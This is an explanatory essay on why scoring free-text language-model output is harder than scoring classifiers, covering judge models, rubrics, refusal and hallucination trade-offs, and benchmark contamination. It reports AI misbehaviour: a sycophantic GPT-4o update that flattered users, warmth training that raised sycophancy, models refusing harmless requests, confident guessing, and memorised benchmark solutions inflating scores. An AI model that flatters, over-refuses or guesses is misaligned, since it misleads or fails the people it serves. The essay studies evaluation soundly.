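# Why evaluating open-ended text from language models is harder than evaluating classification

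## How scoring generated text differs from scoring labels

Evaluators test a machine-learning system by giving it a set of inputs, scoring each output and summarising the scores, usually as an average. The standard methods were developed for classifiers, which sort each input into one of a few preset categories. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also sort things into categories, but people mostly use them to write explanations, summaries, advice and code. This writing is harder to score than a category, partly because of its form.

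### A spam filter and its answer key

A spam filter labels each email "spam" or "not spam". To test it, an evaluator gathers emails, asks people to agree on the right label for each, and compares the filter's labels with theirs. Each email is an *item*, meaning one test question together with any source text. Accuracy is the share of items on which the filter's label matches the agreed one, so a filter that matches on 970 of 1,000 emails has an accuracy of 97%.

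This procedure requires human judgement only to decide the labels, and the rest is counting. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, two evaluators who start from the same predictions, labels and metric will get the same accuracy.

### From two labels to 10²⁵⁰ texts

A language model writes an answer by picking *tokens* (words, word fragments and punctuation marks) one at a time from its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible answers of 50 tokens (two or three sentences). Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the acceptable ones are still far too many to list, and nobody knows in advance which they are.

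Suppose a patient asks an assistant what to do about a missed tablet and, according to the leaflet in the box, patients should skip it and never take a double dose. "Skip it and take the next one at the usual time" is a good answer. So is a longer answer that explains the danger of a double dose, or one that starts by reassuring the patient. This task is an example of *open-ended generation*, which means producing free text where many different answers can be acceptable.

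Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formalize the contrast. They consider the set of all possible outputs of finite length and, within it, the set of correct answers to a given question. Scoring a response means deciding whether it belongs to the set of correct answers. The spam filter has two possible outputs and one correct answer, which the evaluator has already written down, whereas the patient's question has an enormous number of correct answers that nobody has listed. Chandak and colleagues also assume that every response is either correct or not. This oversimplifies the scoring of advice or summaries, which can be accurate but too long, or clear but incomplete.

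### The Key Problem

Nobody can write a complete answer key for free text, so the evaluator must judge whether a new answer means the same as one already known to be good. The best automatic tools for making that judgment are themselves language models.

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to build a complete answer key by recording every correct English translation of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. Annotators typed in alternatives phrase by phrase, and software combined the phrases into whole sentences. For a typical Arabic sentence, one annotator's alternatives yielded about 1.5 million translations, and all the annotators' alternatives together yielded 21 billion. Each annotator spent two hours or more per sentence. The key still lacked some translations that independent human translators had produced. Turning an independent translation into the nearest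 entry required edits equivalent to 19% of the words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese.

About half of those edits were trivial, such as adding an optional "the" or replacing "that" with "this", and better software could account for many of them. But translation is a fairly confined task, because the source sentence determines what the translator has to convey. Answers to a question about a missed tablet can differ in what they mention as well as how they phrase it. Most evaluators also have only one or a few *reference answers*, which are acceptable answers written in advance for comparison. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) notes that so few references can cover only a small part of the range of possible outputs.

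When an answer key doesn't list every correct answer, an output that doesn't match it may still be correct. For example, "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" are different strings but give the same answer. Measures that count shared words allow for some differences in phrasing, but they still compare wording, and the evaluator needs to compare meaning. "Skip the missed tablet" and "do not skip the missed tablet" have almost all their words in common but give opposite instructions.

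The best automated tools for telling whether two sentences are equivalent are the language models being evaluated. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop a widely used software library for testing language models, call this circularity the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). They say it shapes the whole field, and they sort the usual responses into three groups: narrowing the task until a machine can check the answer, having a model grade it, or paying people to grade it.

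The most common way to narrow an open-ended task is to offer multiple-choice options, but this changes what the test measures, because picking out a right answer is easier than producing one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. It reached 83% on a version of the TruthfulQA benchmark with two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where questions have ten options and guessing yields 10%. This model was trained to find clues in the options, and a model taking the test in the normal way may not use them. Still, some of a multiple-choice score may come from how the wrong options look. Human grading avoids this problem, but experts are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes.

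The remaining option is to have a model do the grading, which is less circular than it sounds because recognising that two answers agree is often easier than answering the question. Chandak and colleagues found that, on benchmark questions with a specific answer, recent models matched responses to a reference about as reliably as people do. People can also check a sample of the grading model's verdicts. Evaluation is therefore still possible despite the Key Problem, but the grader may share the weaknesses of the model it grades, so an evaluator has to test the grader before trusting its grades.

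### Labels go wrong too

Classification scores are also less reliable than they look, because the labels themselves can be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten standard test sets and had crowd workers check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the image dataset ImageNet. Correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked, but they calculated that an increase of just 6% in the prevalence of mislabelled ImageNet pictures would put a smaller model ahead of a larger one.

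For spam filters the effect can be worse, because good filters make fewer mistakes than the people who label the mail. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) cites human error rates of 3% to 7% and gives the example of a filter that is wrong on 0.5% of emails, scored against labels that are wrong on 6%. If all the filter's mistakes fall on mislabelled emails, the errors cancel and its measured error rate is 5.5%. If none do, the errors add up to 6.5%. A filter with twice the true error rate could have a measured rate anywhere from 5% to 7%, so it could score better than the more accurate filter.

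Some emails have no single right label. Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007), in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, quote an estimate that two-thirds of users want unsolicited offers from companies they have already dealt with, while one-third regard them as spam. Relabelling the emails cannot resolve this disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model of human labelling to distinguish cases where people hold different, equally defensible views of an item from cases where they share a view but record it unreliably.

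A sound test set also becomes less reliable over time, because spammers adapt. *A review of spam email detection* (Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) treats the resulting *distribution shift*, a difference between the test items and those the system receives in use, as a central problem of the field. In an earlier study that *AURA* (2026) cites, for example, using a language model to reword the scam emails in a test collection lowered the F1 score of Gmail's filter from 0.97 to 0.89 and that of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, from 0.96 to 0.88. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed spam and false alarms.

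So high accuracy doesn't guarantee a good classifier, and evaluating free text involves all the same problems. But in classification, people judge each item once, before any system is tested. If they correct a wrong label, every email filter, past or future, gets a fairer score. If users disagree about an email, the evaluator can record the full disagreement, such as two-thirds choosing one label and one-third the other. In open-ended generation, people have to judge the answers, and each new model writes new ones, so every test requires new judgments, which may contain new errors.

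### Generated answers that a program can check

Much of what language models produce can be scored clearly. Raschka acknowledges this for multiple-choice questions, exact numbers and code that an evaluator can run. The number of acceptable answers is not what makes evaluation hard, because an evaluator doesn't need a complete answer key when a simple test can identify a good answer. For example, infinitely many programs sort a list correctly, but an evaluator can run any one of them and check whether its output is in order.

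*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined three popular programs that use fixed rules to compare a model's final answer with the correct one. On short mathematical answers, more than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but on average they also rejected 14% of the correct answers, because rules struggle with variations such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". On general science questions, one of the programs recognised only 47% of the correct answers. To establish which answers were correct, Huang and colleagues relied on GPT-4o, a language model, after checking a sample of its verdicts against human ones. Measuring the rules' errors therefore required the kind of judgment that the rules were meant to avoid.

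Small choices in a checker's rules can also change how many correct answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic checkers, describes an audit that tested four configurations of common maths checkers on rewritten but mathematically identical answers. One configuration accepted 95.2% of them and another 53.8%. *General-Reasoner* (2025) found that rule-based checking missed correct answers most often when the answer was a list or a free string of text.

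Tests used to score generated code can fail correct solutions or pass incorrect ones. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public programming tasks, and concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed working code because they required details that the task description never mentioned. Others checked so little that incomplete code passed. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

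Code that passes its automated tests may still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. Roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some were badly written, some broke other code and some did not solve the problem. The maintainers' judgments were imperfect, since they accepted only 68% of the original human changes, all of which the projects had adopted. The estimate of roughly half adjusts for this. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better with maintainers. But the gap between passing a test and being acceptable does not depend on the model's age, because the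 tests never covered everything a maintainer cares about.

The same gap exists for mathematical proofs, where mechanical checking is strongest. The proof-checking language Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi point out that a person or a model still has to read the statement to determine whether it captures the intended problem.

Classification and generation differ by degree, and scoring gets harder as the task allows more freedom in the answer. After an automatic test, almost nothing about a label remains to be judged. For a number, the notation remains, and for a program, whatever the tests omit. For a paragraph of advice, most of the content remains. An automatic test could check whether the dose in an assistant's answer also appears in the leaflet, but not whether the surrounding sentence tells the patient to take that dose or to avoid it.

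### Two assistants and 400 questions

In an invented example, a health service is choosing between two models, A and B, for an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicine leaflets. Its evaluators collect 100 leaflets and write four questions about each, and both models answer all 400 questions.

An answer passes if it is correct, supported by the leaflet and safe. Each of these *qualities* is a way an answer can be good or bad. Support by the source is also called *faithfulness*, and it differs from correctness. An answer that adds a true fact about alcohol that isn't in the leaflet is correct but unfaithful. If the leaflet is old, an answer can repeat an outdated instruction from it and be faithful but incorrect.

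Human *raters* would need weeks to score all 800 answers against this standard, so the evaluators give most of the scoring to a *judge*, a language model that reads the question, the leaflet and the answer and returns a pass or a fail. The judge passes 312 of A's 400 answers (78%) and 296 of B's 400 (74%).

If these were two spam filters, a lead of 16 would mean that A matched the answer key on 16 more items. Here the lead comes from 800 verdicts by a judge, any of which could be wrong, and there is no answer key to check them against. The rest of the text is about whether A is the better assistant.

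## Deciding what a good answer is when its qualities conflict

In the leaflet example, an answer passes if it is correct, faithful to the leaflet and safe. This standard ignores whether the answer covers everything the patient needs and whether its wording suits a worried reader. It also hides the need for somebody to decide which trade-offs are worth making when an assistant can improve one quality by worsening another. The evaluator of a spam filter faces a small version of this choice when weighing missed spam against lost mail, but an answer about a medicine can go wrong in at least five ways.

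### Five qualities

As before, correctness is whether the answer is true, and faithfulness is whether the source supports it. *Completeness* is whether the answer includes everything the reader needs. *Tone* is whether the wording suits the reader, for instance by being clear and polite without causing alarm. *Safety* is whether the answer could harm the reader or, with a general-purpose assistant, help the reader hurt someone else.

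These qualities are often correlated, so distinguishing them requires cases where they conflict. For example, a painkiller's leaflet may give a maximum dose of eight tablets a day when the regulator has since cut it to six.

| Question | Answer | Good on | Bad on |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the most I can take in a day? | Eight tablets | Faithfulness | Correctness, safety |
| The same question | Six tablets | Correctness, safety | Faithfulness |
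| I've had twelve tablets today. What are the side effects? | An accurate list from the leaflet, with no advice to get help | Correctness, faithfulness | Completeness, safety |
| Who makes these tablets? | The wrong company | Safety | Correctness, faithfulness |
| I missed a tablet. What should I do? | "Obviously, you skip it" | Correctness, faithfulness, safety | Tone |

With the old leaflet, neither "six" nor "eight" is both correct and faithful. A model could give both figures only if it had learned the new limit elsewhere. If the evaluators record "eight" simply as a failure, they may blame the model for an outdated leaflet. If they marked correctness and faithfulness separately, they would see that the answer is faithful but false, which suggests that the leaflet is wrong, and they could replace it before comparing the models.

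Which quality matters more depends on the task. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract needs to know what is in it, including any clause that rests on a factual mistake, while a patient needs the correct dose.

The question about side effects raises a different problem. The answer covers everything the patient asked but doesn't tell them to get medical help, which they urgently need. Evaluators have to decide whether to judge completeness against the question or against the patient's situation. Otherwise, two careful evaluators can give the same answer opposite marks.

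### Whether a score measures the quality

Even when evaluators agree on how to define a quality, a score can measure something else. An evaluator might score faithfulness by counting how many of an answer's words appear in the leaflet, and a model that pasted in whole paragraphs would score highly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where it was needed because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly.

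In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a language model benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A model that reasons well could still lose marks by misreading a question or making an arithmetic mistake, so Bean and colleagues recommend testing those skills separately.

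Evaluators can look for a mismatch in several ways. A test should cover all the important parts of the phenomenon, a property psychologists call content validity. Its scores should agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not correlate strongly with measures of different things (discriminant validity). For example, if evaluators make an answer friendlier without changing its facts, its correctness score should stay the same. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

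To find out how benchmark designers handle validity, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

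Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of harmlessness. In 61.2% of the papers, the phenomenon combined several abilities. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching was the most common metric, used for at least some items in 81.3% of the benchmarks, compared with 17.1% for language-model judges and 13.0% for human ratings.

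These percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, nearly half the papers gave no argument that their benchmark measured the right thing, so the reviewers would have to be badly wrong to overturn the main finding.

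Bean and colleagues advise measuring each part of a phenomenon separately, but accept that a combined measure can be useful when no single measure is adequate. The quality of an answer about a medicine has several parts, and they can conflict.

### Conflicts within one answer

Some conflicts arise because an answer has to be short. An answer about a missed tablet could also mention the danger of taking a double dose, what to do after missing several days, and when to call a pharmacist. Each addition makes the answer more complete but the main instruction harder to find.

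One workable rule is to require a caveat only if some patients would do the wrong thing without it. "Skip it, and never take two at once" may satisfy that rule in eight words. Good writing can remove much of the conflict between caveats and brevity, so evaluators don't have to accept a long answer to get a careful one.

Evaluators have reason to be wary of a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for scoring answers, that awards marks for caveats such as "I think" or "this may vary". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, along with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. The models' phrasing scored 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Marks for hedging would therefore reward some correct answers that didn't need a hedge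 and miss about three-quarters of the wrong ones. The models had not been asked to state their confidence, and they might do better if they were.

### Conflicts that training creates

Training a model to be warmer can make it less truthful, even though a single answer can be both warm and truthful. For example, a model can kindly tell a sad person that the Earth is not flat.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning, and trained five models on the results. They compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

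The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and warmth training raised them by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

Since any retraining can damage a model, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 13 points lower and 3 points higher. The warm models' replies were shorter than the originals', but their error rates were still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length. Warmth is therefore the likely cause, although the two styles may differ in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining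 it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

The damage mostly did not show up on standard tests. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. An evaluator with only these results and a tone score would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

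The study doesn't show that a warm model has to be less accurate, because all five models date from 2024 and a developer who trained for warmth and accuracy together might avoid the problem. The health service still has a reason to test a friendly assistant with questions from patients who are upset or mistaken.

OpenAI had a similar problem with a released product. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to make the model's answers *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

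OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, to its training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

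OpenAI's test results had looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. Its explanation of what went wrong in training is its own early assessment, so it is weaker evidence about causes than Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. The failure of the evaluation is clearer, because the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, the quality that got worse.

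### Refusing harmless requests

If only harmful answers count against a model, it can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a comparison of eight model releases, places refusals in the least harmful category of its rating scale. Anthropic's Claude models scored low on harmfulness partly because they refused most often. A safety evaluation therefore also needs to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

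Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both numbers for 21 models with downloadable weights. These are four of their results on OR-Bench, a benchmark known for harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
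| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the rate of unsafe answers and the rate of refusing harmless requests were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). Airavata did badly on both and Qwen did well on both, so a safe model doesn't have to refuse many harmless requests. But comparing models from different developers can't show what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious, which may still make it less helpful. The rates of unsafe answers are also less certain than the refusal rates, because the two language models that Al Hasan and Biswas used as judges disagreed more about unsafe answers.

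Refusal rates depend heavily on the requests. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 ordinary user prompts, some of which may have deserved a refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 12 harmless prompts about biological research, trying each five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. We can't predict how often a model refuses in everyday use from 12 prompts in a sensitive field, but a biologist would learn more from them than from the 100,000 ordinary ones.

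Rewording a harmless request can also change whether a model refuses it. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that standard tests measure how often models refuse harmless prompts but not how easily a paraphrase changes the decision. This matters for medicine leaflets, because a question about the maximum dose of a sleeping pill may come from a careful patient or from someone in danger. A refusal would withhold information that both can read on the leaflet in the box. A better answer might give the maximum dose and explain where to get urgent help, and the rubric has to allow for such an answer.

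### Guessing or admitting ignorance

An assistant may also decline because it doesn't know. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models still produce *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who choose between models by such scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

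Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold that the evaluator chooses. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the confidence threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60%, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain.

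The evaluator also has to include the marking scheme in the question, because a model can't adjust to an unstated penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

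The same experiment tested a simple remedy in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the question did not include a marking scheme, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included the scheme, a version of the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

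Newer models still differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, at the test's launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

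Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%, on Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, but its scores imply a rate above 50%.

A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that always abstained would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the same page (8%). The company therefore also publishes a net score that counts wrong answers against right ones, equivalent to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 out of 100 and has an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave partial answers or none to about 9%. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would score about 43.

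The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Giving a wrong dose can do far more harm than replying "please ask your pharmacist", so the health service should set a high threshold for questions about doses. It could set a lower one for questions about storing the tablets.

Advice doesn't always fit into right, wrong and "I don't know". One answer can be right about the missed tablet and wrong about alcohol, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are incomplete and don't account for the size of an error. If a patient asks "Can I take it with ibuprofen?" without naming the medicine, the assistant should ask which medicine the patient means. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 5.7% of 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption, and 52.0% were wrong. If a scoring scheme gives a clarifying question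 zero points, asking one scores no better than giving up.

### Averages, separate scores and hard failures

Suppose the health service now scores its two assistants on three qualities, and each score is the share of the 400 answers that are acceptable on that quality. The evaluators can combine the scores by multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results.

| | Correctness | Faithfulness | Tone | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
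|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.833 | 0.816 |

B wins with equal weights, and A wins when correctness counts most. B leads by 0.30 in tone and A leads by only 0.08 in correctness, so tone decides the result even when the weights are equal. B wins if tone gets more than about 21% of the weight, and A wins if it gets less than 6%, however the evaluators divide the rest. Between those thresholds, the winner depends on how they weigh correctness against faithfulness.

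A weighted average produces a decision and requires evaluators to state their priorities as numbers. They should choose the weights before they see the scores, because otherwise they could pick weights that favour the model they already prefer. But gains on one quality can offset losses on another. With equal weights, 40 more answers with a pleasant tone would cancel out 40 more incorrect ones, a trade few patients would accept. Raters also disagree about how much each quality matters.

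Separate scores keep the information that an average discards. A hospital with different priorities can apply its own weights, and a developer can see what to fix. Artificial Analysis, for example, measures style in a separate benchmark, AA-PersonalityBench, instead of mixing it with correctness. But separate scores don't settle which model is better when A leads on two qualities and B on the third. They also don't show whether the same answers fail on more than one quality. Given A's scores of 0.90 and 0.80, the share of its answers that are both correct and faithful could be anywhere from 70% to 80%.

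A hard-failure rule gives an answer no credit if it fails on an essential quality. Artificial Analysis uses one in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, where a document that meets every criterion still gets nothing if it contains a material hallucination. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI adopted a similar rule for whole models, committing to block a model's launch over problems such as deception or hallucination even when the model's other metrics look good. The argument for such rules is strongest in medicine, because politeness doesn't make up for telling someone to take a double dose.

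Hard failures have drawbacks too. A harmless unsupported remark about packaging can count as heavily as a dangerous dose, and one mistake by the scorer can make a good answer fail. Hard failures can also reward refusals. Under the health service's pass standard, "please ask a pharmacist" might pass every time, because it contains nothing false, unsupported or unsafe. The evaluators can prevent this by failing any refusal to answer a question that the leaflet covers.

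The health service should put the pass standard first, because a patient can tolerate a blunt answer more easily than a wrong one. The evaluators should publish the separate scores alongside it and use tone to choose between assistants that do about equally well on the essentials. A leads B by 78% to 74% on the pass standard, so B's better tone should decide the choice only if that lead is too small or too unreliable to matter.

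## Choosing test questions the model has not seen and users would ask

A's lead of 78% to 74% comes from 400 questions written by the health service's evaluators. The lead is a good guide to how well the assistants will serve patients only if neither model was trained on the questions and patients would ask similar ones. People who test spam filters must check both things too, but training on test questions is harder to detect with open-ended text because it can improve a model's answers without making the model copy any.

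### How test questions leak

*Contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, reach the model before or during the test. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens, many from the public web, so any benchmark posted online may end up in the training data.

In the simplest leak, the training text contains the question and its answer word for word, so the model can reproduce the answer without working it out. The training text may also contain a reworded or translated copy. Developers may also train a model on new questions that share the test's format and subject. A model with web access can find the answer during the test, even if its training data did not contain it.

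Training on the same kind of task is legitimate, since practice with medicine questions may make an assistant better at answering them. It does change what the score means, because some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format. The leaflets can be public, because both models receive the leaflet with each question. Only the question and what counts as a good answer to it have to be new.

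Even a small leak matters when two models are close. Suppose 40 of the 400 questions leaked into A's training data, and A passes 95% of those and 76% of the rest. Its score is

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 76% = 77.9%,

which is almost exactly the 78% that the evaluators measured. On unseen questions A would pass only 76%, so the leak would account for about half its lead over B. If B had seen the same 40 questions, both scores might rise by a similar amount and the ranking would survive. Evaluators who only need to choose between models should therefore look hardest for leaks that reached one and not the other.

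### Leaks when there is no answer key

When test material leaks into training data, a spam filter can learn the labels of particular emails, but a model that writes free text can also learn how answers are graded. Suppose the health service's rubric gives marks for naming the medicine, warning against a double dose and saying when to ring a pharmacist. A model trained on this rubric could learn to include all three in every answer, and it would then score well even on new questions.

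The style of reference answers can leak to a model that has memorised none of them. If every reference consists of two short sentences and a warning, a judge that compares each answer with a reference may pass more answers from a model that adopts this pattern, because they look more like the references.

Evaluators will struggle to detect either leak because there is no copied sentence to search for, and the gain spreads over all the items, so the model does no worse on fresh questions than on old ones. It also isn't always clear that the leak is a problem, since a rubric that lists what patients need is sensible to learn from, and a hospital might give the same list to new staff. It becomes a problem when an answer satisfies the criteria without helping, for example by adding "ask your pharmacist" to a reply about where to store the tablets. Evaluators can check for this by showing some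 of the answers to pharmacists who have never seen the rubric and asking whether a patient could act on them. If A's lead disappears, A was probably better at meeting the rubric than at answering patients.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, and stopped using it in February 2026.

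OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, flawed tests and leaked solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests with unstated requirements like those in SWE-Bench Pro.

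The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that were hard for a model. But OpenAI still found about 82 flawed tasks among the 500. Even if the other 418 were sound, a model that had not seen the solutions would have been unlikely to score much above 84%.

A model that has seen the original repair can avoid this problem if it remembers the unstated detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software project being repaired, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Leaks and bad tests therefore make each other worse, because memory helps most when the task description omits details that the tests require.

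To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had access to the solution and 15 turns to get each model to produce it, while another model checked that GPT-5 did not reveal too much. All three tested models reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the task, in at least some cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identifier.

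This is strong evidence that all three had trained on some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many points the leak added to their scores, and a model that can't reproduce a repair from memory may still have learned from it.

SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI soon stopped recommending because of its broken tasks, had also leaked, though less badly. The same probing produced some memorised material but no complete repair. Scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). Ganhotra also found that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 mentioned evidence of memorisation in a footnote to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic attached a similar footnote to its coding results for Claude Opus 4.7.

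### Searching for copies

The usual way to look for leaks is an overlap search, in which a program splits each test item into runs of several consecutive words, called n-grams, and looks for the same runs in the training text. The public *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* does this for several open collections of training data. Outsiders can't do it for most models because developers rarely publish their training data. An overlap search also falsely flags stock phrases such as "keep out of the reach of children", and it misses paraphrases and translations.

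Paraphrases and translations of test questions can get into training data by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives the developers' own account of how this happened with Soofi S, a language model that a German research consortium released in July 2026. The consortium meant to train the model on reworded questions from 25 benchmarks, using only the portions that the benchmarks' creators had set aside for training. GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has no such portion, and its entire test set is stored on the hosting site Hugging Face under the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by label, so it took the test questions, including the subset known as GPQA Diamond, and the model trained on reworded versions in English and German.

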